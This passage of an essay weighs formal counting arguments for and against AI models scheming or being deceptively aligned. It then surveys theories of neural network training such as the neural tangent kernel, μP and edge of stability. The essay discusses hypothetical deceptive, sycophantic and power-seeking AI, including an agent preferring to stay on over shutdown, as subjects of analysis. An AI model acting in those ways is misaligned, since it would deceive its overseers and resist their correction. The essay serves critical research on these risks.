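However, the conclusion depends on $l$ being smaller than $a$, and I chose numbers that make it smaller. Hubinger thinks it probably is smaller but accepted that people could dispute this. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out, and Hubinger agreed, that the argument also assumes only one objective without a long-term aim scores well enough to survive training. Many different objectives might track the reward almost perfectly. If 512 of them took 20 bits each, together they would outweigh all the deceptive objectives by two to one. The argument also assumes that every way of filling in the last 15 bits gives a goal for which scheming is worthwhile.

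Greenblatt could have raised that doubt about a purely verbal argument. But with the formal version we can calculate how many such objectives it would take to reverse the conclusion, and I can't see how to do that with the verbal claim that "there are lots of ways to be a schemer".

Hubinger said that the reasoning behind Belrose and Pope's count matched no well-defined mathematical object, and compared it to an essay on why 0.999... is not equal to 1 by someone with no definition of the real numbers. Turner disagreed, and I think Turner was right. Giving equal weight to each function in a finite set is well defined, and the absurd prediction follows from it, so a proof-checker would pass the whole calculation. We know that its premise is wrong about networks because people have trained networks and seen them generalise.

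Using a formalism does expose arguments in which people change what they are counting halfway through. Hubinger set readers an exercise about data points that lie on a line. The faulty argument is that there is one way to implement a line but many ways to memorise the points, so memorising is more likely. But a huge number of programs also implement a line, since anyone can take the shortest one and add comments that do nothing. The mistake is to count functions for the line but programs for memorising.

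Belrose also thought that this kind of talk needs mathematics. In a reply to another commenter, Belrose wrote that to make "lots of ways" precise, we have to define the set we are talking about, a measure over it, and how that measure relates to the probabilities of the AI systems we might actually get. An early draft of the post included some of this.

### A formalism that predicts overfitting

Hubinger thought that if the count over functions was a formalism, it was clearly a bad one, because it predicts overfitting, and the most basic fact a formalism in this area should predict is that networks generalise.

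One advantage of a formalism over a vaguer argument is that evidence can refute it more clearly. Equal weights over functions implied that generalisation on the addition problem was all but impossible, so a single network that generalises is enough to reject the formalism. The vaguer argument gave overfitting only "substantive weight", which Carlsmith could still call reasonable after the evidence came in.

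Passing the test is much weaker evidence. Any prior that strongly favours simple functions predicts that networks will generalise, but these priors may still make different predictions about scheming. If we keep the universal prior because it passes, we should keep the others as well.

A formalism can also become untestable if its users interpret every result as agreeing with it. When a commenter asked Hubinger why networks with more parameters generalise better, Hubinger gave two answers. The first was that a larger network has room for algorithms that need more computation, so computational limits matter less in choosing between algorithms and simplicity matters more. This claim about how networks work could be tested. The second was that, if Occam's razor is right, a learning method generalises exactly as well as it approximates a simplicity prior, so larger networks must approximate one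 better. This reasoning can't predict which size will generalise better, because if smaller networks had done so, it would have implied that they approximate the prior better.

### Adjusting the formalism to networks

Kolmogorov complexity seemed to Hubinger to capture some important facts about how networks generalise but to be badly wrong about others. He was not attached to it, and Belrose and Pope were free to use another formalism as long as it was mathematically consistent.

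Consistency is a weak requirement, though. Every row of the table for the lamp box comes from a consistent prior, yet the probability of "copy A" ranges from 0.004 to 0.82. We would need to know something about the lamp to choose between the rows.

Belrose objected that networks are not programs of varying length. Hubinger replied that it was "trivially easy" to restrict the formalism to algorithms of a fixed size, and Belrose asked for an example. The lamp box with 12-bit programs is an example. If "copy A" takes 3 of the 12 bits and each of the seven other rules takes 8, the remaining bits can take any value, so "copy A" has $2^9=512$ programs and the others have $7\cdot 2^4=112$ between them. The probability of "copy A" is 512/624, which is 0.82 again.

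Hubinger is therefore right that a fixed length need not change the answer. But the example works because the computer ignores the leftover bits. A network has no obvious leftover bits, so researchers have to study networks to find out whether a simple function leaves more of the network's parameters free to vary.

Hubinger also prefers priors that limit the amount of computation, and said that most such adjustments leave the main conclusion about deception unchanged. This fits Hubinger's advice elsewhere to build several different models, all probably wrong, and see whether they agree. Hubinger did this for deceptive alignment with two accounts of training, one in which the result depends heavily on the route that training takes and one in which it hardly does. Both seemed to give a similar prediction.

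Agreement between wrong models is good evidence only if they are wrong in different ways. The two accounts of training differ in an important respect, so their agreement is some evidence. But the universal prior and its fixed-length version both assume that shorter descriptions are more likely, so we should expect them to agree whether or not that is true of networks. The effect of adjusting a model is also not always obvious. Hubinger once thought that a prior favouring small circuits (fixed arrangements of logic gates) might rule out deceptive alignment, but later decided that it doesn't.

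## The case that a wrong formalism is worse than none

In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose wrote that using "an obviously incorrect formalism" is much worse than using none. Belrose would discard models like the universal prior altogether, while Hubinger would keep an imperfect model and adjust it, or build several and compare them.

Belrose still saw value in mathematics and, in the same comment, pointed to rigorous work on networks' bias towards low-frequency functions, whose output changes slowly as the input changes. Belrose also trusts the prior for very wide networks with random parameters, because theorists derive it from the network's design and from how engineers choose its starting values.

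The wide-network derivation isn't exactly true of any real network either, since it assumes infinite width, so Belrose can't think that every idealisation is worse than nothing. But the derivation gets more accurate as a network gets wider, and researchers can measure its error at a given width. They have no similar way to make a network gradually more like a computer reading coin tosses from a tape and check that the error shrinks.

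Turner, who blogs as TurnTrout, sided with Belrose in the comments. Together they made four complaints: the universal prior describes the wrong process, its notation makes weak assumptions harder to criticise, it makes conclusions seem better supported than they are, and Hubinger was wrong to expect critics to supply a replacement.

### A circuit of fixed size

The universal prior covers programs of any length, running for any amount of time. Belrose pointed out that SGD searches over the parameters of an arithmetic circuit whose structure, size and running time never change. A network with a billion parameters still has a billion after it has learned something trivial, and each pass through it takes the same number of steps. SGD therefore can't select for shorter or faster programs.

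The universal prior ignores running time. It treats the function that gives the digits of π as simple because a program of a few hundred bits can calculate any digit if it runs for long enough. A network with a fixed number of steps can't calculate digits far enough along, and would have to store them.

The choice of formalism also matters for arguments about scheming. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had argued that the universal prior is "malign" because some short programs simulate whole worlds, and intelligent beings in one of those worlds might work out that someone is using the prior and manipulate its predictions. Belrose was willing to accept that a learner using this prior could scheme, and took that as a reason not to model networks with it. A network could not run such a program, because simulating a world takes far more running time than any network has.

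Hubinger's answer was again to fix the size of the programs or limit their computation. A speed prior penalises long running times, and a circuit prior favours small circuits. Either would deal with the example of π. Belrose rejected both, because SGD doesn't choose between circuits of different sizes or speeds.

Turner was harsher in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, calling the universal prior "totally irrelevant" and an even weaker basis for a counting argument than functions, which at least have something to do with neural networks.

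Belrose is right about the mismatch, but a model can describe the wrong mechanism and still predict well. Turner's memo cites some evidence that the share of parameter space a function takes up is a good guide to how likely SGD is to find it. If functions with short programs take up more of parameter space, the universal prior could give roughly the right answer for the wrong reason. Hubinger needs evidence for that connection, which the derivation from coin tosses doesn't provide.

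The mismatch also matters less for catching mistakes in other people's reasoning, the use Hubinger defended in the comments, because a model can help with that without being true of networks. The model would do no harm if nobody believed its predictions. Belrose and Turner therefore need to show that it misleads people in order to show that it is worse than nothing.

### Assumptions behind the symbols

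Turner thought that the symbols in Hubinger's formal argument for deception were "formalizations of hand-wavy intuitions" and made the argument harder to evaluate. One of them, $l$, is the number of bits a model needs to specify that it has a long-term objective. Using $l$ requires three assumptions: that a network divides into parts, one of which is its objective; that the length of an objective's description affects how likely training is to produce it; and that what people ordinarily mean by "simple" corresponds to a short program on some universal computer. Hubinger didn't explain how to measure $l$ in a real network.

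Turner also criticised a talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, in which Hubinger introduced simplicity by asking how many bits it takes to find a model in the space of all possible models. Turner pointed out that this could mean at least two things, the length of the model's description in some code or how rare the model is. If one in 1,024 random parameter settings gives the right behaviour, finding one takes 10 bits in the second sense, however long the model's shortest program is. An argument that is correct under one reading may fail under the other.

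Hubinger had also said there was only one "saint", a model with good values of its own. Turner objected that this can't be a count of parameter settings. If we swap two units in a network's hidden layer, along with their connections, the network computes the same function. A layer of 100 units can be arranged in about $10^{158}$ orders, so a single saint would normally have that many copies. The same is true of a schemer, so we can't infer from this which is more common.

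Hubinger answered that a talk has to be informal, and that the informal version was not the real reason for believing the conclusion. Hubinger agreed that the lack of a more careful written version was "a pretty fair objection". Most of Hubinger's published formal analysis was about sycophancy, where a model says what a human would believe instead of what it knows, because that was more tractable than deception.

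These examples don't really support Turner's complaint about symbols, because the confusion came from ordinary English that sounded mathematical. When Hubinger wrote out a formula, readers quickly found its assumptions. Greenblatt noticed that the formula allowed for only one objective without a long-term aim. After reading Greenblatt's comment, Turner could restate the argument as an empirical claim that people can dispute without knowing what a universal computer is: the length of an objective's description affects how likely SGD is to find a network that pursues it.

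Turner was still not persuaded, and could not recall any case where formality had helped an argument about deceptive alignment rather than obscuring it or giving it "unearned credibility".

### Mathiness

Economists have had a similar dispute. Paul Romer's *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015) uses "mathiness" to mean writing that mixes words and symbols, as real mathematical theory does, but leaves "ample room for slippage" between them.

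Romer's good example is Robert Solow's 1956 growth model. The word "capital" matches a variable in Solow's equations, and the variable matches both figures in the national accounts and machines that people can see. Romer contrasts this with a 2010 paper by Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott, which adds an input to production called "location". Location has no unit of measurement and refers to nothing anyone could observe. McGrattan and Prescott assert without explanation that a country's supply of it is proportional to its population. Romer asks whether another 70-year-old retiree adds as much location as another 5-year-old. Hubinger's $l$ has much the same problem, since it appears in a formula but nobody knows how to observe it.

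Other parts of Romer's paper support Hubinger. Michele Boldrin and David Levine made verbal claims that seemed to rest on known mathematical results but were false. Romer thinks they would have caught the error if they had written down a formal argument closely tied to their words. His remedy for mathiness is better mathematics. He also warns that readers who have wasted too much time on bad mathematics will stop taking any mathematics seriously.

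People also disagree about which papers count as mathiness. Equitable Growth's *The Theory of Growth and Inequality* applies the label to a paper by Per Krusell and Tony Smith, whose criticism of other economists Romer had followed. So the label doesn't settle whether a paper's mathematics is disconnected from the world.

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, found the same fault in their own field. An experienced researcher once told Lipton that a paper needed more equations, because reviewers tend to take them as a sign of technical depth. Steinhardt admits that he included a discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains" that had little to do with his paper's algorithm. They also discuss the paper that introduced Adam, a variant of SGD that worked very well in practice. The paper included a theorem that Adam converges on convex problems, where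 the loss has no separate valleys for training to get stuck in. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the theorem was of doubtful relevance, and other researchers later showed that its proof was wrong.

The theorem's failure didn't make Adam work any worse, and experiments had already shown that Adam worked. An argument about the goals of future AI systems has no such experimental support, so a reader who is too impressed by its mathematics is less likely to be corrected.

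But Lipton and Steinhardt found that informal explanations in scientific papers can also gain undeserved credibility by sounding technical. The paper that introduced batch normalisation, a way of rescaling the signals inside a network during training, said that it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift". The term roughly means changes in the distribution of those signals, but the paper never specified how to measure them. Another paper repeated the explanation as "well-known", though later work suggested that it may be wrong.

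### An irrelevant equation

In *The nonsense math effect*, Kimmo Eriksson (2012) tested whether meaningless mathematics impresses people. Through an online labour market, Eriksson recruited 200 American adults who said they had a postgraduate degree and had read research reports. Each person read two abstracts from well-cited papers, one about food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait and the other about how a criminal record affects black and white job seekers.

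For each participant, Eriksson chose one of the two abstracts at random and added a sentence to it. The sentence stated that a mathematical model "is developed to describe sequential effects", and gave an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither original abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for. Participants rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. The table shows how much higher they rated the abstract with the equation.

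| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The overall advantage is statistically significant but small, less than a quarter of the standard deviation between participants. Experience with research didn't seem to reduce the effect, since people who had read more than 100 research reports were at least as impressed as those who had read between 10 and 100. The group with scientific degrees showed no effect, but with 69 people the margin of error is about 4.6 points either way, so the equation could have had a small effect on them too.

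Eriksson did not test whether mathematical training explains the difference between fields. The experiment also used only one equation and two abstracts, and there seems to be no direct replication. Eriksson does cite a similar experiment by Weisberg and colleagues (2008), in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychological phenomena more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists.

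If the effect is real, it should be weakest among the people who argued with Hubinger, since most of them could follow the mathematics. But Turner's memo also opens with concern about lobbyists and activists in Washington, some of whose proposals seemed to rest on unsound arguments. Politicians and their staff are probably more like the participants who were impressed.

However, Turner's other remarks suggest that few people had heard of the formalism based on the universal prior, so it probably did little to persuade Washington. Turner had discussed the ideas in Belrose and Pope's post with dozens of people, and none had mentioned an argument like Hubinger's. Carlsmith's report, which Belrose and Pope were trying to refute, contained no formal argument for scheming.

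### The power-seeking theorems

Turner's own earlier work is better evidence that a formalism can mislead. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves that in environments with certain symmetries, optimal behaviour tends to involve gaining power.

For example, suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose between three others. Each of the four outcomes has a random reward, drawn in the same way. Swapping the rewards of any two outcomes gives another reward function that was just as likely. Because of this symmetry, each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is optimal with probability 3/4.

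This is a mathematically correct counting argument over reward functions. Applying it to a trained network requires assuming that the network behaves like an optimal agent and that its goals are distributed like the random rewards. The paper cautioned that real policies are rarely optimal, and that the results don't prove that superintelligent AI systems will seek power. A commenter replied that the title could still give readers that impression.

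Turner later agreed with much of the criticism. The memo calls the paper and its sequel "irrelevant counting arguments" and says Turner misdirected thousands of hours into proving such theorems. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the leading theorems of this kind face five challenges.

The sequel no longer assumed that agents behave optimally or can observe everything. Turner had found that the result depended more broadly on whether changing the reward or some other setting can redirect the decision-making process towards different outcomes. In a post about this work, TurnTrout described the focus on optimal policies as misleading and reported feeling that sharing the new result would "just make it worse". But TurnTrout also wrote that the sequel, unlike the first paper, has a chance of applying to realistic agents.

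So the formalism helped Turner find out which assumptions mattered. But it also took up years of work on a question Turner came to think was the wrong one, and proving the result correctly did not reveal this.

### Does a critic owe a better model?

Hubinger had offered to consider any concrete mathematical model that led to a different conclusion about deception. Turner called this "a very strange burden of proof", since finding a fault in a model and building a better one are separate tasks. The memo adds that some arguments can't be repaired because the whole approach is wrong.

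Turner had once defended the opposite position. When the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo said that thinking about optimal policies was misguided, because the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex, Turner compared the theory to the physicist's spherical cow. Turner argued that it is better to start with a simple model and then ask which real-world differences matter than to tell everyone not to think about spherical cows.

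Ngo replied that this cow also had infinite weight, so the model that seemed to predict it would roll downhill really predicted it would swallow the hill. Ngo thought that Turner needed to give a reason to expect the simplification to improve people's understanding, since some simplifications make it worse. As an example of managing without the model, Ngo said that someone who knows almost nothing about optimal play in the video game StarCraft can still say that AlphaStar, a system that plays it, won't take over the world. Turner later added a note to the exchange saying that Ngo had been "very right".

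Turner is right about the burden of proof. We can reject a bridge design that leaves out the wind without designing another bridge. It is also up to Hubinger to support the view that most realistic adjustments would leave the conclusion about deception unchanged, not up to critics to find an exception.

Hubinger asked for less than Turner's complaint suggests, since he would have accepted any consistent formalism. But a critic doesn't need to provide even that. Belrose and Pope could show that a style of argument leads to a false conclusion just by following it correctly.

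Critics take on a burden of proof when they make their own predictions. Turner wrote in a memo that once we undo the update from the counting argument, the probability of scheming "plummets". That follows only for people who believed in scheming mostly because of that argument, since anyone else who rejects it is left with the probability their other evidence supports. Belrose went further and suggested that the bias towards low-frequency functions is itself evidence against scheming.

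Turner's prediction also covered only models that learn mainly by predicting text and then get light training on human feedback, not systems that developers deliberately train as agents. When a commenter asked about very long training that rewards a system for achieving outcomes, Turner agreed that this "could be a very bad idea", because training for agency might well produce agency. Turner didn't offer a formal model of that case, and Hubinger had by then come to expect more from experiments than from theory on whether training produces deception.

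## The case for approximate theories that predict measurements

The wide-network prior that Belrose trusts is an approximation that researchers can check against real networks. Simon and colleagues want a whole theory that is approximate and checkable in the same way. They call it "learning mechanics", after the branches of physics. They made their case in April 2026 and revised it in November.

Worst-case bounds give a limit on how badly a network can perform. Learning mechanics would instead use unproven approximations to calculate what typically happens during training, then check the answers by experiment. Simon and colleagues set seven requirements for the theory, including that repeatable measurements support every major claim and that the theory be explicit about where it stops working. Those two requirements would rule out most of the arguments about scheming.

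Proponents of approximate theories are optimistic because engineers choose the rule that updates a network's parameters and can record every parameter at every step, whereas physicists had to infer the laws of motion from observations. The difficulty is working out what the update rule does to billions of interacting parameters.

Physicists handle similar problems by solving simplified cases and taking limits. The ideal gas law comes from a calculation with infinitely many particles, yet it works well for a real container of gas. Many theorists hope that a large network likewise approximates an infinite one. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis, and say that finding a general benefit of finite size that networks can't get any other way would refute it.

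### Deep linear networks

Without its nonlinear steps, each layer of a network only multiplies its input by a matrix, so the whole network can represent only what a single matrix can. Training is still nonlinear, because the layers multiply one another. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved the equations that describe this training in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013).

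They first split the correlations between inputs and outputs into separate components, each linking one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs. In a data set about living things, a strong component might be the difference between plants and animals, and a weak one the difference between robins and canaries. Let $s$ be a component's strength in the data and $u$ the strength with which the network has learned it so far. With one hidden layer,

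$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=2u(s-u),\qquad u(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/u_0},$$

where $u_0$ is the value of $u$ at the start and $\tau$ is one divided by the learning rate. The component grows slowly at first because $u$ itself is on the right-hand side. Each layer's weights change at a rate proportional to the other layer's weights, so when both are tiny, neither changes much. Then growth speeds up, and it levels off as $u$ approaches $s$.

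Suppose one component has strength 4, another has strength 1, and both start at one millionth. The strong one is half learned at $1.9\tau$, when the weak one has reached less than 0.005 per cent of its final value. The weak one is half learned at $6.9\tau$. The network therefore seems to learn in stages, with long plateaus between them.

The derivation assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, that the learning rate is very small, and that the starting weights keep the components from interfering with one another. Saxe and colleagues dropped the last assumption and simulated networks that started from small random weights and learned 32 items, each with 1,000 features generated from a branching tree. The formula was still a reasonable approximation for both linear and nonlinear networks. But they warned that how well it fits nonlinear networks probably depends on the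 task. Small weights keep a nonlinear network nearly linear early in training, and the formula should fail once the weights grow.

Less obviously, the theory also predicted that training time would level off as networks got deeper, given suitable starting weights and the best learning rate for each depth. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks of 3 to 100 layers on handwritten digits and found that it did. The best learning rate also fell in inverse proportion to depth, as they had calculated.

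The order in which a network learns may matter more for generalisation than how fast it learns. If the strong components are signal and the weak ones mostly noise, a network learns the signal first. Theorists have suggested this as one reason that networks generalise. Nonlinear networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones. According to *Neural networks* (2023), choices that work when training deep linear models without labels also work for highly nonlinear ones. But a linear network can't learn most of the functions that people use networks for.

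### The neural tangent kernel

A different simplification keeps the network nonlinear in its inputs but makes it linear in its parameters. If the parameters $\theta$ stay close to their starting values $\theta_0$, the output is approximately

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

Now take one training step on an example $x'$ for which the output is too low by $e$. With a squared loss, the step moves the parameters by $\eta e\,\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The output for some other input $x$ then rises by

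$$\eta e\,K(x,x'),\qquad K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0).$$

$K$ is the neural tangent kernel. It is large when the parameter changes that raise the output for one input also raise it for the other, so it measures how much the network generalises from $x'$ to $x$. In a linearised network, $K$ stays the same throughout training. Training such a network to convergence with small steps and a squared loss therefore gives the same function as kernel regression, an older method that predicts the answer for a new input from that input's similarity to each training example.

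Theorists can calculate the average error of kernel regression on new data. They split the function to be learned into the kernel's eigenfunctions, basic patterns that each have an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ saying how strongly the kernel favours them. In a standard approximation without noise, $n$ examples are enough to learn a fraction

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}$$

of pattern $i$, with $\kappa$ chosen so that all the fractions add up to $n$. Each example therefore adds one unit to a fixed budget, and patterns with large eigenvalues take the biggest shares.

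Suppose a kernel has 10 patterns with eigenvalue 1 and 1,000 with eigenvalue 0.01. With 100 examples, $\kappa$ is 0.1. The network learns 91 per cent of each favoured pattern and 9 per cent of each of the others. It will generalise well if the true function consists of favoured patterns and badly if it doesn't.

This answers the question that the counting arguments left open, at least for linearised networks. The network's design determines its gradients, which determine the kernel, and the kernel and the data together determine which functions the network learns from few examples. The theory doesn't need to assume that all functions, programs or goals are equally likely. Simon and colleagues report that the calculated errors closely match the measured ones. The theory also reproduces double descent, in which error on new data rises and then falls again as a network grows, contrary to the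 old belief that larger networks must do worse.

### Lazy and rich training

The theory fails when the parameters move far enough to change the kernel. Chizat and colleagues showed in 2019 that whether this happens can depend on the size of a constant that multiplies the network's output. Simon and colleagues reproduced their experiment. They trained a "student" network with 200 hidden units to imitate a "teacher" network with three. With a constant of 30, the student's hidden weights barely moved, although the loss fell. When the constant was 0.1, the weights grew a lot and gathered around the teacher's three directions.

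With a large multiplier, tiny changes in the weights are enough to correct the output, and theorists call the training "lazy". Training is "rich" when the multiplier is small, because the weights then have to move a long way and the network builds new internal features as they move. Simon and colleagues compare the two to a material that springs back from a small force but permanently changes its structure under a large one.

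Width can have the same effect as the multiplier. Engineers usually scale the starting weights by one over the square root of the width, so that signals neither vanish nor explode. With this scaling, an infinitely wide network is exactly lazy, because negligible changes in its hidden units add up to a large change in the output.

Other theorists found that whether very wide networks learn features depends on how their weights scale with width. An infinitely wide network learns no features if the final layer's weights shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the width, but it does learn them if those weights shrink in proportion to one over the width.

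Fixed features are also why the kernel theory overstates how much data networks need. Suppose the right answer depends on only one direction in a 1,000-dimensional input space. A rich network can align its hidden units with that direction so that the others don't affect its output, but a lazy network has to use the random directions it started with. Theorists have proved that, for some tasks of this kind, networks that learn features need fewer examples than kernel methods.

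Belrose's preferred prior has a similar weakness. Simon and colleagues treat it as the counterpart of the lazy limit, so predictions based on it would miss whatever depends on a network learning new features. But the kernel theory's failure was easier to discover than a failure of the universal prior would be, because the theory implied that hidden features stay fixed during training, and researchers could check whether they did. The kernel theory remains useful where its assumptions nearly hold, and there is some evidence that they do when engineers fine-tune a language model (train it a little further on a new task).

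### One learning rate for every width

Studying these limits led to the programme's best-known practical result. Engineers must choose hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, before training starts, and the best values usually change with the size of the network. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) found that the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten as they widened a small image classifier from 256 to 8,192 units per layer. Trying dozens of learning rates is too expensive for a network that costs millions of dollars to train.

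They illustrate the problem using a network with one input and one output, $f(x)=(V\cdot U)\,x$, where $U$ and $V$ are lists of $n$ weights. Under the usual scaling, the entries of $U$ have size about 1 and those of $V$ about $1/\sqrt n$. One training step with a learning rate of 1 adds $\theta U$ to $V$ and $\theta V$ to $U$, where $\theta$ depends on the error. The new output then includes the term $\theta\,(U\cdot U)\,x$. Since $U\cdot U$ is a sum of $n$ squares of about 1 each, this term is about $n\theta x$, so for the same $\theta$, the output of a network 100 times as wide changes by about 100 times as much.

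Dividing every learning rate by the width would stop the jump, but it would also make training lazy. Maximal update parameterisation (μP) instead scales the initial weights and learning rate separately for each layer. In the example, it starts the entries of $V$ at about $1/n$, divides the learning rate for $V$ by $n$ and multiplies the learning rate for $U$ by $n$. The term that caused the jump becomes $\theta\,(U\cdot U)\,x/n$, which is about $\theta x$ at any width. Each entry of $U$ also moves by about $\theta$, so the hidden layer keeps learning however wide it is.

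If every layer changes by about the same amount at every width, the best base learning rate should stay about the same too. Yang and colleagues found that it did. In the image classifier, the best rate for a width of 128 was also the best for 8,192. The method worked for language models as well:

- They tuned a model with 13 million parameters and used its settings for one with 350 million. It did better than the published results for BERT-large, a model of that size, and all the tuning cost about as much as training BERT-large once.
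- They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion. It beat the published results for the version of GPT-3 of that size, and the tuning cost 7 per cent as much as the training.

These comparisons show that the transferred settings were good, but not that they were the best, since nobody had searched for the best settings at full size. The experiments that varied the learning rate at each width test the theory more directly.

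The theory covers only width. Yang and colleagues found that settings also transfer, with some exceptions, between networks of different depths and between training runs of different lengths, but they had no derivation for this. Settings that control overfitting, such as the penalty on large weights, did not transfer. Even for width, the theory concerns the infinite limit and doesn't fully explain why transfer works so well between the moderate widths that engineers use. μP is also mainly a theory of how to reduce training loss. It helps engineers train a large network well, but it doesn't predict which of the functions that fit the data the network will learn.

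### Training at the edge of stability

The learning rate also affects the shape of the region where training ends up. Near a minimum, the loss in one direction is approximately $\frac12 ax^2$, where $a$ is the curvature. Each step of gradient descent multiplies $x$ by $1-\eta a$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With a curvature of 20 and a learning rate of 0.09, the factor is $-0.8$, so $x$ jumps from one side of the minimum to the other but shrinks. With a learning rate of 0.11, the factor is $-1.2$ and the jumps keep growing. In general, the jumps grow when the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$.

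This old calculation suggests that training will diverge if the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$ in any direction. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the largest curvature, or sharpness, throughout training. It kept rising until it reached $2/\eta$, then stayed at or just above that value. The loss began to fluctuate but continued to fall over longer periods.

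One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 units and was trained on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. With a learning rate of 0.01, the boundary is 200. After the sharpness crossed it, the parameters swung back and forth in ever larger jumps, as the calculation predicts, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. Training then recovered, which the calculation does not predict. In another run, they waited until the sharpness had settled at 200 and cut the learning rate by a third, which moved the boundary to 300. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new boundary.

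They also tried gradient descent with momentum, which carries a fraction $\beta$ of each step into the next. This moves the boundary in the simple calculation to $(2+2\beta)/\eta$, and the sharpness settled there instead.

Other theorists later explained the recovery by keeping one more term in the approximation of the loss. When the parameters jump back and forth across a valley, the average gradient they experience is roughly

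$$\nabla L+\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S,$$

where $S$ is the sharpness and $\sigma^2$ the mean squared size of the jumps. The second term pushes the parameters towards flatter regions. Larger jumps push harder, until the sharpness falls back below the boundary and the jumps shrink. In 2025 Cohen and others used this idea to predict the whole path of training for several kinds of full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses all the training examples, and the predictions closely matched what real networks did.

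But almost nobody trains large networks on the full batch. With SGD, the sharpness is still influenced by the learning rate and batch size but does not settle at a fixed value. Sharpness also rises less in wider networks and doesn't rise at all in the lazy limit, so studying only that limit would not reveal the effect.

No one has a general explanation of why sharpness rises. Cohen and colleagues do not claim that sharpness is connected to generalisation. Simon and colleagues' list of open problems includes why keeping sharpness low sometimes helps.

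### Predicting individual images

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, predicted what a network does beyond its training data. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and creates a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it little by little. The puzzle is how this produces new pictures, since a model that removed noise perfectly could only reproduce its training pictures. At each step, it would estimate which training picture the noisy one had come from and move the noisy picture towards it. The estimate would become more certain as the two grew closer, until the model had copied the training picture exactly.

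Real models create new pictures, so they must fall short of the perfect solution in some systematic way. Kamb and Ganguli looked for the reason in the design of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over a picture. Each pixel's update therefore depends only on a patch of nearby pixels (locality), and the same rule applies wherever the patch is (equivariance). They derived the best possible noise remover under these two restrictions. It compares the patch around each pixel with every patch in the training pictures, weights the training patches by similarity, and moves the pixel towards the weighted average of their central pixels.

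Different parts of a picture can now copy from different training pictures. Suppose there are only two training pictures, one all black and one all white, and each patch is three pixels by three. The perfect solution can produce only those two pictures, but the restricted one can produce any black-and-white pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of its patch. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

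The formula needs no training, but Kamb and Ganguli took its patch size from the trained networks, where it shrinks as the noise disappears. They then gave the formula and the networks the same starting noise and compared each pair of resulting pictures. The table shows the median $r^2$ for two network designs, where 1 means a perfect match.

| Training pictures | ResNet | UNet |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.94 | 0.89 |
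| Clothes (FashionMNIST) | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The theory even reproduced the networks' mistakes. Networks trained on images of clothes sometimes generated trousers with three legs, and the formula produced the same trousers from the same noise. In the late stages of generation, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so whether a part of the picture becomes a leg does not depend on how many legs there are already.

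The result for UNets on faces comes from a version of the theory without equivariance, which uses each pixel's position. Kamb and Ganguli found that this version fitted better. They explained that a UNet can use information from the whole picture, and that eyes and mouths appear in similar places in all the training pictures. Their explanation is reasonable, but they worked it out after seeing the results.

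All of these were small networks and small pictures. Many diffusion models also use attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence each other and so violates the assumption of locality. For one such model trained on CIFAR-10, the theory's median $r^2$ over 100 pictures fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the theory of perfect noise removal. The model often seemed to form a recognisable object from part of the patchwork that the formula predicted. The theory was therefore less accurate when locality failed, but still informative.

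### Chan's criticism

In *Quick Paper Review*, the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan (2026) was not convinced that this work amounts to a scientific theory of deep learning. Chan thought Simon and colleagues had made a better case that some theory will exist than that it will be broad or useful. Chan argued that the field has so far mainly explained facts people already knew, and that engineers could have found the notable exception, μP, by experiment or with a simple toy model. The engineers Chan had spoken to did not find such theories useful for large language models.

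The criticism that these theories only explain known facts applies to some results more than others. Researchers measured the edge of stability before anyone could explain it, and extra limbs in generated pictures were well known before Kamb and Ganguli explained them. But Saxe and colleagues calculated how training time depends on depth before testing it, and Kamb and Ganguli's theory predicts which picture a network will produce from a given sample of noise, which no one knew beforehand. Chan's review doesn't discuss either of these predictions. The fact that μP was derived from a toy model is a weak objection to learning mechanics, which relies on toy models by design.

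Chan's complaint about ambition is harder to answer. Learning mechanics isn't meant to identify which algorithm a particular network has learned, so nobody could use it to audit that network. Simon and colleagues largely accept this. They compare their theory to physics, the study of networks' internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology, which they consider furthest from their own work. They answer sceptics in general by saying that sciences usually take decades to develop and that theories of small parts of the system are already useful.

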